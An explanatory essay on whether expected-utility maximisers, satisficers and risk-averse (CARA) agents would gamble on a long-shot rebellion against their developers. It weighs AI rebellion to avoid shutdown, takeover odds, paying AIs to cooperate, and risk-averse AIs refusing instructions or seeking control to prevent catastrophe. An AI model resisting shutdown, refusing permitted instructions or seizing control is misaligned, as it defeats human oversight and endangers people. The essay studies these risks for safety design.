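# Do agents that are not expected-utility maximisers also take desperate long-shot gambles?

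## What is a long-shot gamble, and why would a maximiser take one?

A long-shot gamble is a choice that will probably fail but would bring a large gain if it succeeded, chosen over a safer option. People take one when they buy a lottery ticket, and a losing army takes one when it attacks against heavy odds. In AI safety, the study of how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it, the concern is that an AI system whose goals differ from its developers' might rebel, trying to escape human control even though the attempt would almost certainly fail.

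Much of the discussion of this danger assumes an agent that weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total. (An agent is anything that chooses between options, such as a person, an animal or a computer program.) It is harder to say whether other kinds of agent would gamble in the same way, so this section first explains why this kind does.

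### Expected utility

In decision theory, utility is a number that measures how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by the probability that the act will lead to it.

*Notes on Pascal’s Mugging*, an online essay on decision theory, describes a bet on a fair coin in which an agent gains $6 on heads and loses $4 on tails. Half of $6 is $3 and half of −$4 is −$2, so the bet has an expected value of $1, compared with $0 for refusing. An agent that cares only about its average winnings takes the bet, and over many such bets it will almost certainly grow richer.

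A maximiser is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility. It could value anything, such as money, knowledge or paperclips, the stock example in AI safety of a goal that people do not share. The simplest assumption is that its utility is linear in resources, so twice the resources have twice the utility. Such an agent is risk-neutral, which means that it values a sure 50 units and an even chance of 100 units equally. Other maximisers value each extra unit less than the one before, and some of the results below differ considerably for them.

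### The test gamble

Suppose an agent can either attack or cooperate. Attacking has a 1 in 10,000 chance of yielding 1 billion units of resources, and otherwise yields 0. Cooperating yields a guaranteed 100, 50 or 0 units, depending on the version of the gamble. We can offer this test gamble, with the same numbers, to any design of agent.

The 100 units stand for a fair payment, which gives the agent as much as it wants from cooperating, and the 50 units stand for a payment that falls short of that. In the version with 0 units, cooperating means letting the developers shut the agent down and getting nothing it values.

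For a maximiser with linear utility, attacking is worth one ten-thousandth of 1,000,000,000 units, or 100,000, while cooperating is worth 100 at most. The agent therefore attacks, although it will fail 9,999 times out of 10,000. Halving or doubling the payment would not change its choice.

| Cooperating pays | What it stands for | Attacking is worth | The agent attacks if its chance of success is above |
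|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | A fair payment | 100,000 units | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| 50 units | A payment below what the agent wants | 100,000 units | 1 in 20,000,000 |
| 0 units | Shutdown | 100,000 units | 0 |

The last column is the sure payment divided by the prize. To make the agent cooperate for 100 units, someone would have to cut its odds of success more than a thousandfold. Otherwise, they would have to raise the payment above 100,000 units, which is a thousand times the fair payment but only a ten-thousandth of the prize.

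Under the same rule, an AI with better odds would demand much more to give up the gamble. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal by the research organisation Forethought for making AI systems more cautious, describes an AI that values paperclips linearly and believes it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. Its developers would have to offer it more than half of the universe's resources to keep it from rebelling. Even to get it to do a task that lowered its odds from 50% to 49%, they would have to offer almost 2% of the universe's resources. An AI that received more than half of the universe might also soon be able to seize the rest, and it might not believe the offer in the first place.

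### Large prizes and worthless alternatives

The linear maximiser attacks in all three versions, but not always for the same reason. When cooperating yields 100 units, the agent gives up something worth keeping because the prize is large enough to outweigh the poor odds. A long shot taken for this reason is a payoff-driven gamble. When cooperating yields nothing, the agent gives up nothing by attacking. This is a nothing-to-lose gamble, a long shot that the agent takes because the safe option is worth little or nothing to it.

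Shrinking the prize while holding the odds fixed separates the two causes. If the prize falls from 1,000,000,000 units to 500,000, attacking is worth 50 units in expectation, so the linear maximiser cooperates for a payment of 100. When the alternative is shutdown, it still attacks, and would do so even for a prize of one unit, because a ten-thousandth of a unit is more than nothing. With the original prize and shutdown as the alternative, both causes are present, and either would be enough to make it attack.

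This is why a design can prevent one kind of gamble and not the other. Suppose a maximiser's utility rises with resources up to 100 units and then stops. A billion units are worth no more to it than 100, so attacking is worth only 0.01, and the agent cooperates if offered 100 units, or even 50. If its only alternative is shutdown, which is worth 0, it attacks. The ceiling removes the attraction of a huge prize but leaves the alternative worthless. A payment that raises the safe option from 0 to 100 units gives the agent something to lose. This is enough to stop the agent with the ceiling from attacking, but the linear maximiser attacks regardless.

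The alternatives to a gamble may well be worthless to the agent in many cases. Forethought expects that a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, would face shutdown or modification as soon as it began openly pursuing them. If its developers offer it nothing for cooperating, it has little reason not to rebel, even if it wants few resources.

### How poor odds weaken the motive to fight

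In *The Basic AI Drives*, an influential early argument for expecting conflict, Omohundro (2008) gave less attention to the odds. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies, such as a tendency to improve themselves, unless their designers explicitly counteract them. Later writers extended this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that survival and resources are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all have some reason to seek them.

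Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, replied that such drives are less threatening in an AI that could plausibly defeat humanity but could not count on doing so. Worse odds reduce the danger in two ways. The AI is less likely to win if it fights, and it has less reason to fight, because it must weigh the expected utility of aggression, including the chance of failure, against that of cooperation.

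A formula makes the comparison exact. Write *S* for the agent's utility if an attack succeeds, *F* for its utility if the attack fails, *C* for its utility from cooperating, and *p* for the chance of success. A maximiser attacks when

*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *C*,

which, as long as success is better for it than failure, is the same as

*p* > (*C* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*).

The right-hand side is the chance of success that the agent requires before it will fight. If cooperating is half as good as winning and failure is worth nothing, the agent needs better than even odds, so poor odds will reliably deter it. For the linear maximiser with a payment of 100 units, the required chance is only 1 in 10,000,000. As Shulman's argument predicts, attacking is worth less to this agent as its odds fall, dropping from 500,000,000 units at even odds to 100,000 at 1 in 10,000, but that is still far more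 than the payment. In the shutdown version, *C* equals *F*, so the required chance is zero and the agent will fight if it has any chance of success, however small.

So how well poor odds deter an agent depends on how much it values cooperation compared with victory. Shulman concluded that if robustly safe AI systems prove infeasible, developers could still reduce the risk by building systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy. They could also credibly commit to narrowing the gap in utility between cooperation and successful aggression. Either measure raises the chance of success an agent would need before it preferred aggression to cooperation.

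### The rest of the agent's incentives

The test gamble leaves out most of what would affect a real decision to rebel. In the second essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith objects to arguments that move from "power would be useful to this AI" to "this AI will seek power". He argues that having some incentive is not enough, and that one has to consider all of the AI's options and motives together to judge whether rebelling is better for it overall.

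Carlsmith simplifies the choice to one between the AI's best rogue option and its best non-rogue option. The chance of success matters, and so do four attitudes:

- satisfaction, or how good the non-rogue option is for the AI;
- ambition, or how much it values the power that success would bring;
- inhibition, or how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way;
- failure aversion, or how much it dislikes trying and failing.

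Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, after which she would have to live abroad under a false identity. Whether she tries depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she likes her job, how she feels about lying and stealing, and how much she fears the police. Someone who knew only that $10 million is useful could not predict what she would do.

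In these terms, the agent in the test gamble has no inhibition, meaning that failure is no worse for it than shutdown. Failure aversion could change the result, but how much the agent would need depends on why it gambles. A slight aversion can stop an agent that gambles because it has nothing to lose, if the prize adds little, while an agent drawn by a large payoff may gamble despite a very strong aversion. For the agent whose utility stops rising at 100 units, attacking in the shutdown version is worth only 0.01 units, so a penalty for failure slightly above 0.01 units will stop it. The linear maximiser with a payment of 100 would attack unless the penalty were about 99,900 units.

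Carlsmith also explains why older writing on AI risk could skip these details. Much of it assumed a superintelligent system that could take over the world very easily and in many ways. Such a system need not worry about failing, and it can probably find a route that its inhibitions permit, so its choice depends only on whether it prefers having taken over to the best alternative. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible, though far from certain, that a system might have so large an advantage. Any weaker system must also weigh the chance of failure, which is very high in a long-shot gamble.

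An AI must also meet some conditions before incentives matter. To rebel in the way Carlsmith has in mind, it must make plans and act on them, consider rebellion among its options, and care about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be useful. A textbook maximiser is assumed to meet these conditions, but a trained system may not.

Carlsmith distinguishes two means of prevention, shaping an AI's options and shaping its motivations. Moving from the shutdown version of the test gamble to the version that pays 100 units changes the options, while replacing the maximiser with an agent that chooses by another rule changes the motivations, in a broad sense.

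### Fanaticism

Philosophers have studied pure cases of payoff-driven gambles, mostly without AI in mind. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) starts with a case named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. You have $2,000 to give to one of two charities. One would spend it on malaria bednets and would certainly prevent one death. The other does speculative research into computing with an exotic form of matter, and your donation would have a tiny chance of bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence in the far future. If value adds up across lives without limit, the research has the higher expected value, even if its chance of success is 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>.

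Fanaticism is the general principle behind that verdict. It is the view that for any sure good, however large, and any probability above zero, however small, there is a finite prize so large that having that probability of winning it is better than the sure good. The linear maximiser satisfies this principle because it prefers the gamble whenever the prize is larger than the sure good divided by the probability. If the sure good is 100 units and the probability is 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>, any prize above 10<sup>102</sup> units is large enough.

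Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call nearly the same property recklessness, and they show how an agent can reach it by steps that each look sensible. In their example, you hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with a probability about 0.1% lower, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the payoff by ten and only slightly increases the risk. After 50,000 exchanges, you hold a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years that works less than once in 10<sup>21</sup> times, so you will almost certainly die without gaining any extra time.

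Beckstead and Thomas show that an agent that ranks options by expected value is reckless exactly when the value of payoffs has no upper limit. Without a limit, some prize is always big enough to make up for a low probability of winning, but with one, the probability can become so low that no prize makes up for it.

Being fanatical is a stricter condition than taking the test gamble. A maximiser whose utility is linear up to 10 billion units and then flat would attack in all three versions, because the prize is well below its ceiling. But it is not fanatical, because it would not give up a sure 100 units for any prize at odds of 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>. Beckstead and Thomas likewise find that theories which avoid recklessness still tend to recommend some long-shot bets. The definition also doesn't cover desperation. An agent can reject every fanatical trade and still attack when the alternative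 is shutdown, since any chance of a prize is better than getting nothing for certain.

Jake, a philosophy student at Berkeley, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that superintelligent systems will be fanatical because they will pursue their goals rationally, and any agent that does so will be fanatical. A reader replied that they might instead have utility with an upper limit. The reply is correct, because an agent with such a limit can still be a perfectly good maximiser. Agents that are not maximisers can face the problem too. Wilkinson notes in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that various decision theories have fanatical implications, so learning that an agent does not maximise expected utility does not settle whether it will refuse a long shot.

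Researchers have proposed or studied several alternatives to the maximiser. A satisficer settles for an option that is good enough. A quantilizer picks at random from the top-ranked fraction of a set of ordinary actions. An agent that follows prospect theory, a model of how people choose, judges outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and usually overweights small probabilities. A learned policy is the behaviour a system acquires through training, whether or not the system represents a goal. Today's language models are of this kind.

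## Is expected utility itself to blame?

An expected-utility maximiser can refuse the test gamble. Maximising expected utility means weighting utilities by their probabilities, which doesn't determine how much utility a billion units should have. Two maximisers who agree about the odds can still choose differently if one values the billionth unit as much as the first and the other hardly values it at all.

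### Linear, concave and bounded utility

An agent that is risk-averse in resources values each extra unit less than the one before, so its utility function is concave. It prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, it would rather save 10 lives for certain than gamble on equal chances of saving 9 or 11.

Suppose the utility of *w* units is the square root of *w*. A billion units have a utility of about 31,600, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting them has an expected utility of about 3.2. A sure 100 units has a utility of 10 and a sure 50 units about 7.1, so this agent cooperates for either payment. But the square root has no upper limit. If the prize grew to just over 10 billion units, the attack would have an expected utility above 10, and the agent would give up its 100 units to try it.

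The same is true of any agent whose utility has no upper limit. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a concave utility function can still be unbounded if the value of extra units doesn't fall quickly enough.

However, the prize may be too large to exist. An agent whose utility is the natural logarithm of *w* + 1 would give up a sure 100 units only for a prize of about 10<sup>20,043</sup> units, but the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms.

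| Utility of *w* units | The agent cooperates for a sure payment above | The agent gives up a sure 100 units for a prize above |
|---|---|---|
| *w* (linear) | 100,000 units | 1,000,000 units |
| √*w* | 10 units | 10,000,000,000 units |
| ln(*w* + 1) | 0.002 units | about 10<sup>20,043</sup> units |
| 1 − e<sup>−0.01*w*</sup> (bounded) | 0.01 units | no prize is large enough |

At these odds, it takes even less to deter the logarithmic agent than the bounded one. But the logarithmic agent becomes bolder as it grows richer. Suppose it already owns 1,000,000 units and will keep them even if the attack fails. Another 100 units would add only about 0.0001 to its utility, while the attack would add about 0.0007 on average, so it now attacks.

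### Constant absolute risk aversion

The bounded function in the table is an example of constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. Its general form is

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e<sup>−α*w*</sup>,

where *w* is the agent's wealth and α sets how quickly utility approaches its ceiling of 1. Forethought's proposal, which Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill wrote and published in June 2026, recommends training AI systems to approximate this function. It counts future payments as part of an AI's wealth, at their present value, and uses α = 0.01 per dollar as its main example.

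If one unit is worth a dollar, a sure 100 units has a utility of 1 − e<sup>−1</sup>, or about 0.63, and a sure 50 units about 0.39. A billion units has a utility of almost exactly 1, so attacking has an expected utility of about 0.0001. The agent therefore strongly prefers to cooperate for either payment. To attack, it would need about a 63% chance of success against a payment of 100 units, or about 39% against 50.

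The smallest payment that deters the agent solves 1 − e<sup>−0.01*x*</sup> = 0.0001, which gives *x* ≈ 0.01 units, or about one cent. It would take ten million times as much to deter the linear maximiser.

If the CARA agent would get no resources by cooperating, though, it attacks whenever it has any chance of success. So does every other expected-utility maximiser that prefers some resources to none, whatever the shape of its utility function, provided that failure is no worse than shutdown.

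A CARA agent accepts some risks. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) calculates the value of an even chance of $100 or nothing to an agent with α = 0.01. The average of e<sup>−0.01*X*</sup> over the two outcomes is 0.684, and −100 × ln(0.684) is about 38, so the agent values the bet at about $38. It would choose a sure $39 over the bet, but the bet over a sure $37. It would also prefer a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5.

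The agent also does not become bolder as it gets richer. Existing wealth of *w*<sub>0</sub> multiplies the distance between each outcome's utility and the ceiling by the same factor, e<sup>−α*w*<sub>0</sub></sup>, so the agent ranks its options the same way. Forethought treats this as a major advantage over other kinds of risk aversion, because an AI that earned wages would not become more inclined to rebel as its savings grew.

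### A 51% chance of payment against a 50% chance of takeover

In the test gamble, the payment is certain and the attack is a long shot. Forethought considers a much harder case, in which an AI believes it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and only a 51% chance that humans will honour their offer if it cooperates. The AI gets $0 if its takeover fails or if humans break their promise.

Let *c* be the AI's estimate of the chance that it will receive the payment, *p* its estimate of the chance that a rebellion would succeed, and *x* the payment. Since an enormous prize has a utility of almost exactly 1, the AI cooperates when

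*c* × (1 − e<sup>−α*x*</sup>) > *p*,

which, as long as *c* is greater than *p*, is the same as

*x* > (1/α) × ln(*c* / (*c* − *p*)).

With α = 0.01, the payment must exceed 100 × ln(51), or about $393 (Forethought gives about $394). If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, this equals a wage of about 10 cents a day. For a system producing 100 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, that is about 1.2 cents per million tokens, roughly 0.1% of what leading developers charged for their best models in 2026.

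The formula also shows when no deal is possible. As *c* falls towards *p*, the required payment grows without limit, and once the AI thinks payment is no likelier than a successful rebellion, no sum is enough. A deal is very easy to reach in the test gamble because the AI's chance of winning is only 1 in 10,000. Even if the AI thought it had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being paid, an offer of about 10.5 units would make it cooperate.

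This is a precise version of Shulman's suggestion that developers could reduce the danger by building systems whose demands are cheap to satisfy. The AI would prefer a 51% chance of $394 from its developers to a 50% chance of the whole universe from an outsider. Forethought argues that developers can make small promises believable by keeping them over a long period, and that an AI has more reason to distrust outsiders, whose offers might be tests. It still suggests paying far more than the minimum, partly in case developers have misjudged how risk-averse the AI is or how much it trusts them.

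### How much risk aversion?

A ceiling does not help if it is too high. Forethought also considers an agent with α = 0.000001, which is almost risk-neutral about ordinary sums. This agent is roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing. In the case with a 50% chance of takeover and a 51% chance of payment, the required offer rises to about $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day. Forethought argues that this could still be good value for the labour of a very capable AI.

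In the test gamble, this agent narrowly prefers attacking to cooperating when cooperating pays 100 units. It would cooperate for about 100.005 units or more. If cooperating pays only 50 units, it strongly prefers to attack. Its utility has an upper limit, but 100 units take it only a ten-thousandth of the way there. Whether a bounded maximiser accepts a particular long shot depends on how close the safe option brings it to its upper limit.

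Too much risk aversion can also be a problem, because it can make an AI prefer a small, nearly certain gain from stealing to a larger, uncertain payment for cooperating. Suppose an AI can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. If its risk-aversion parameter α is 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of about 0.50 and stealing about 0.09, so the AI cooperates. If α is 0.1, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.51 and stealing about 0.63, so it steals. Forethought therefore wants an AI that is averse to huge gambles but will still take a moderate risk for a better payment.

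A ceiling on utility also has a philosophical drawback. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if no increase in the size of some payoff can make up for a slight fall in its probability, and a maximiser with bounded utility is timid. Their example is a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. In an improved version, a win saves 10,000 lives, except that in 1% of wins a fault reduces the number to 999. A further improvement raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the number in a fault to 998. Each change looks like an obvious gain. After a thousand of them, a fault saves nobody, so the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%, while the number of lives a win usually saves has become astronomical.

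An agent with bounded utility must reject one of these steps if the sequence is long enough. An agent that applied CARA to lives, with α = 0.01, would reject the second. A thousand lives bring it so close to its maximum utility that losing one more life in a rare fault matters more than gaining 90,000 in the usual case.

This would be a terrible way to choose between rescue plans. Forethought replies that an AI's attitude to its own resources need not seem sensible to humans or govern how the AI handles everyone else's. Hedge funds already pay risk-averse traders in ways that lead them to take more risk with the fund's money than they would with their own, and developers could pay an AI in the same way.

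### An AI that expects to win

The most obvious objection, which follows from the formula, is that an AI more confident of taking over than of being paid will rebel, however risk-averse it is. Raising the payment cannot fix this, because the payment's utility can never exceed 1. If the AI is 99% sure of victory and 95% sure of payment, it will attack no matter how much its developers offer.

Forethought accepts this, but expects less confident systems to come first. These might include the same AI earlier in training, when it would have reason to suspect that its training might fail, that monitors were watching or that an apparent chance to escape was a test. Developers could also make payment seem more likely by actually paying. This reply is strongest for long shots, since an AI with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success needs very little trust to prefer a deal, but it does nothing to make an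 overwhelmingly powerful AI safe.

### Deals that only delay an attempt

An AI that cooperates while its odds of a successful rebellion are poor might rebel once they improve. CARA doesn't make it loyal to its developers, so a deal lasts only while the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win.

Forethought answers that the delay is valuable because developers could use it to pay misaligned systems to reveal their goals, find security weaknesses, expose secret signals between AIs and help align more powerful successors. It may be impossible to judge the quality of alignment research when an AI first produces it, so developers could promise to pay later. In the case where the AI doubts it will be paid, a payment of $394 today becomes about $633 if the AI has to wait five years.

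One argument for preferring a risk-neutral AI is that it might attack early, when it was almost certain to fail, and so give humans dramatic evidence of the danger, whereas a risk-averse AI might stay quiet until it was stronger. But any early attack has some chance of success, and one that got far enough to convince people might have had a considerable chance. Paying the AI can provide evidence at less risk. If developers let a misaligned AI spend a modest sum as it likes, it has a reason to buy what it wants, which would reveal its goals. However, some people might find this evidence less persuasive than a failed rebellion, and the time gained while a risk-averse AI waits helps only if developers use it well.

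### A risk-averse optimiser

Another objection is that an optimiser trained to avoid risk is still an optimiser. It may put all its ability into making its payment secure, and controlling its developers might be one way to do that.

The objection's premise is correct, because a CARA agent is an expected-utility maximiser, but this does not show that the agent would take desperate long shots. With a sure $394, the agent has a utility of about 0.98. It would still want the remaining 0.02, but would not take a large risk to get it. With a guaranteed $800, it would attack only if its chance of success exceeded about 99.97%. The danger is therefore a takeover that seems to the agent almost certain to succeed, or at least safer than relying on humans to pay.

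Forethought argues that a CARA agent would have little reason to abandon its preferences on reflection, but training might not give a system those preferences in the first place. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, found that risk aversion learned from small gambles carried over only partly to enormous ones.

### Taking over to prevent catastrophes

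CARA utility is bounded above but not below. It falls ever more steeply as outcomes get worse, so the agent is extremely concerned about catastrophes. If seizing control would prevent one, the agent's risk aversion might seem to give it a reason to rebel.

Forethought illustrates the problem with an AI that wants blue paperclips to exist and red ones not to. The AI scores each outcome as the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones, and applies CARA to that score with α = 0.01. An outcome with 2,000 red paperclips and no blue ones has a utility of about −485 million. To avoid a 1 in 100 million chance of that outcome, the AI would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips.

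In the earlier example, the AI chose between a 50% chance of takeover and a 51% chance of payment. Now there is also an independent 20% risk that 2,000 red paperclips will appear. A successful takeover would prevent this, while the payment would let the AI make 394 blue paperclips to set against them. Cooperating seems much worse, because it leaves the full 20% risk of catastrophe, while rebelling halves it to 10%.

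But in just over half of the catastrophes that follow cooperation, the AI has its payment. Cooperating therefore carries a 9.8% chance of an unmitigated catastrophe and a 10.2% chance of a mitigated one. The utility function is so steep here that the payment of 394 blue paperclips removes about 98% of the loss, so the mitigated cases add very little. Cooperating is about as bad as a 9.998% chance of an unmitigated catastrophe, which is slightly better than the 10% chance from rebelling, so the AI cooperates.

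The margin is narrow because $394 is close to the minimum payment. A larger payment would widen it, but could not reduce the risk from cooperating below the equivalent of 9.8%. The argument also assumes that the AI can receive its payment and do some good with it even if the catastrophe happens. If the catastrophe would destroy whatever the AI had bought, the payment would not offset any of the harm, and takeover would look better. The comparison is less close for a long shot. An attack with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success is very unlikely to prevent a catastrophe, so even a 1% chance of a useful payment of 100 units would be worth more to the AI.

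An AI might also want control in order to make the future more predictable. Small human choices can have large, unforeseeable effects on how many paperclips eventually exist, and an AI that ruled the world would be less exposed to them. Forethought calculates that this adds little to the payment needed for the AI to cooperate. If a successful rebellion would produce 1,000 extra paperclips, the payment rises from enough for 392.95 paperclips to enough for 393.18, however unpredictable the other outcomes are.

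Forethought concedes that a CARA agent might refuse a useful instruction because following it would slightly raise the risk of catastrophe. The agent will tolerate an instruction that doubles the risk if it is more than 50% confident that it could still receive and spend its payment in a catastrophe. At 90% confidence, it will tolerate a tenfold increase. A thousandfold increase, which is possible when the initial risk is tiny, requires confidence above 99.9%.

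The problem is worst for an AI that cares only about human welfare and is as risk-averse about welfare as it is about resources. Such an AI might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a small chance of an even worse fate. Forethought therefore advises developers not to combine CARA with the goal of maximising welfare without constraints, and considers CARA better suited to systems that aim to follow instructions within fixed limits.

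## Does a satisficer refuse the gamble?

A satisficer takes any option that is good enough and has no reason to hold out for more. This could prevent payoff-driven gambles, because an agent content with 100 units has no use for a billion. How a satisficer responds to the test gamble depends on whether its target applies to an option's average result, to every result the option might have, or to the chance of a good result.

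### Simon's original rule

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon developed the idea of satisficing in the 1950s as an account of how people choose. Economists assumed that a rational person knows every option and can say how good and how likely each outcome is. Simon replied in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that there was no evidence that people make such calculations in complex situations.

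In Simon's simplest model, every outcome is either satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might count any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. The seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but if offers arrive one at a time and each needs an answer before the next comes, it makes sense to take the first satisfactory one. Satisficing also saves a great deal of work. By looking for a good move rather than the best one, Simon could assess a middle-game chess position by examining fewer than 100 of about 10<sup>24</sup> legal lines of play. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he still justified satisficing as a way to reach good enough decisions with a reasonable amount of computation.

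Simon's rule is extremely cautious, though he didn't intend it to be. The agent looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. With a target of 100 units, it would cooperate for 100 units rather than attack, however large the prize, because attacking might yield 0.

If cooperating yields 50 or 0 units, neither option is satisfactory, and the agent needs another rule. Simon suggested that people who can't find a satisfactory option either lower their target or search for more options. An agent whose target falls to 50 will accept 50 units. When cooperating means shutdown, which yields 0, the target has to fall to 0 before cooperating is acceptable. At that point attacking is acceptable too, because it can't yield less than 0.

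Simon also thought that targets rise when satisfactory options are easy to find. An agent that receives 100 units every time might raise its target to 150, and the usual 100 would then be too little.

People seem to dislike gambles of this kind. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the odds. They were reluctant to choose it and tried to invent safer options that the problem didn't allow.

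Taken literally, though, Simon's rule would make it hard to do anything, because almost every real action has some unsatisfactory possible outcome. It would forbid a drive to the shops as well as an attack that was 99.99% likely to succeed. Later versions of satisficing avoid this by taking account of probabilities, and some of them therefore allow the long shot.

### Three rules with the same target

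Suppose an agent has a target of 100 units. At least three rules that use probabilities go by the name of satisficing.

An expected-value satisficer accepts any option whose expected value reaches the target. Attacking has an expected value of 100,000 units, so it is always acceptable. Cooperating for 100 units is also acceptable, and the rule doesn't determine which of the two the agent chooses. Cooperating for 50 or 0 units falls below the target, so the agent must attack.

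A capped-utility agent is the maximiser from the first section whose utility stops rising at 100 units. Attacking is worth only 0.01 to it, so it cooperates when cooperating is worth 100 or 50 units and attacks only when cooperating is worth 0.

A target-probability agent maximises its chance of ending up with at least 100 units. Attacking gives it a chance of 0.0001. Cooperating for 100 units gives it a chance of 1, so it cooperates. Cooperating for 50 units gives it a chance of 0, the same as cooperating for 0 units, so in both cases it attacks.

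| Rule | Cooperating pays 100 | Cooperating pays 50 | Cooperating pays 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-value satisficer | Either | Attacks | Attacks |
| Capped-utility agent | Cooperates | Cooperates | Attacks |
| Target-probability agent | Cooperates | Attacks | Attacks |

When cooperating yields 50 units, two of these agents attack, but for different reasons. The expected-value satisficer makes a payoff-driven gamble. It requires an average of at least 100 units, which a 1 in 10,000 chance provides only if the prize is at least 1,000,000 units. Attacking for a prize of 500,000 units would not be acceptable to it. The target-probability agent makes a nothing-to-lose gamble, because 50 units are worth nothing to it. It would attack even for a prize of 100 units.

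A small shortfall therefore matters far more to some satisficers than to others. If developers offer 99 units instead of 100, the capped-utility agent loses 1% of what it wants and still cooperates, but the expected-value satisficer and the target-probability agent attack. Animals and people also tend to take risks when a safe option would leave them short of what they need, for reasons the next section explains.

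The exact wording of a target can also matter. If the target-probability agent needed more than 100 units rather than at least 100, it would attack even when offered exactly 100.

Of these agents, only the expected-value satisficer departs from expected utility theory, and it is also the only one that might attack when offered everything it wants. The target-probability agent maximises expected utility, with a utility of 1 if it reaches the target and 0 if it doesn't. The capped-utility agent is an expected-utility maximiser by definition.

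### Capping the average or capping the outcome

An early online debate about satisficers in AI safety was partly about this difference. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong (2011) described an agent that wants paperclips and is content once its expected number reaches 9, so it can stop when it is 90% sure that it has made ten. Armstrong mainly argued that such an agent might rewrite itself as a maximiser (discussed in a later section).

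A commenter replied that this agent in effect has the utility function min(E[paperclips], 9), meaning the smaller of 9 and the expected number of paperclips. The agent averages over all possible outcomes before applying the cap. Suppose it can have either 9 paperclips for certain or a 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips. The gamble has an expected value of 10 paperclips, which the cap reduces to 9, so the agent is indifferent between the two.

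The commenter thought it more natural for a satisficer to maximise E[min(paperclips, 9)], which caps each outcome before averaging. The enormous prize then counts as 9 paperclips, and a 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of it is worth almost nothing, so this agent takes the 9 certain paperclips.

A huge prize can make up for poor odds only if the agent averages before it caps. The average then includes the prize's full size, so a big enough prize can lift any long shot's score to the target. If the agent caps first, no prize can count for more than the target. In the test gamble, attacking scores min(100,000, 100) = 100 when the agent averages first and 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01 when it caps first.

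Another commenter suggested that a satisficer might make modest demands that others would probably grant, rather than try to take over the world, which would provoke opposition and could end in defeat. This is a good argument about an agent that caps each outcome, because such an agent gains nothing from winning more than it needs and loses a great deal by failing. The argument is much weaker for an agent that caps the average, because an attack with a 99.99% chance of defeat can still have an average payoff that meets the target.

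When the cap applies to each outcome, an agent that is 90% sure it has made ten paperclips has an expected utility of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so it can still gain by making more or by checking the ones it has. Armstrong mentioned this as a drawback of bounded utility, since it could leave an agent obsessively counting its paperclips.

### Choosing among acceptable options

When cooperating yields 100 units, the expected-value satisficer's rule permits both options. The same can happen with other numbers, because a satisficer with an easy target may find thousands of options good enough, whereas a maximiser rarely finds two options exactly tied for best.

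A commenter on Armstrong's post described a choice between 20 paperclips for certain and a 90% chance of an astronomically large number, and was confident that a satisficer would take the 20. Someone replied that both options exceed the target, so the agent is indifferent and needs a tie-breaking rule.

Armstrong's central objection to satisficers, made in 2015, was that their behaviour is undefined. His example was an agent that can meet its target by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It might just press the button, or it might first send out a machine to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button. Both would meet the target equally well. Designers who want a satisficer to do no more than necessary have to build in that preference separately.

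Most of the work of making an expected-value satisficer safe therefore falls to the tie-breaking rule. In the version that pays 100 units, the possible rules include these:

- Choosing at random between acceptable options, the agent attacks half the time.
- Taking the acceptable option with the highest expected value, it always attacks, like the linear maximiser.
- Taking the one most likely to yield at least 100 units, it cooperates.
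- Taking the fastest, it attacks if an attack would be over sooner than the work it is being paid for.

Simon held that a satisficer takes the first satisfactory option it examines. He admitted that this often makes its choice hard to predict. For example, no theory predicts the order in which a chess player will consider moves. The house seller is easier to predict, since buyers determine the order of the offers. Developers might likewise be able to offer an AI a fair payment before it starts looking for ways to attack, but this would protect them only as long as the payment met the AI's target.

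Requiring the agent's expected utility to stay above the target in the future as well would leave a loophole. Cooperating for a guaranteed 100 units meets this requirement, and an attack normally would not, because the agent would almost certainly learn that it had failed. But a participant in the discussion pointed out that an agent under this rule could blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the target, since its expectation can't fall if no new information arrives. In the test gamble, the agent could launch the attack and then avoid finding out what happened.

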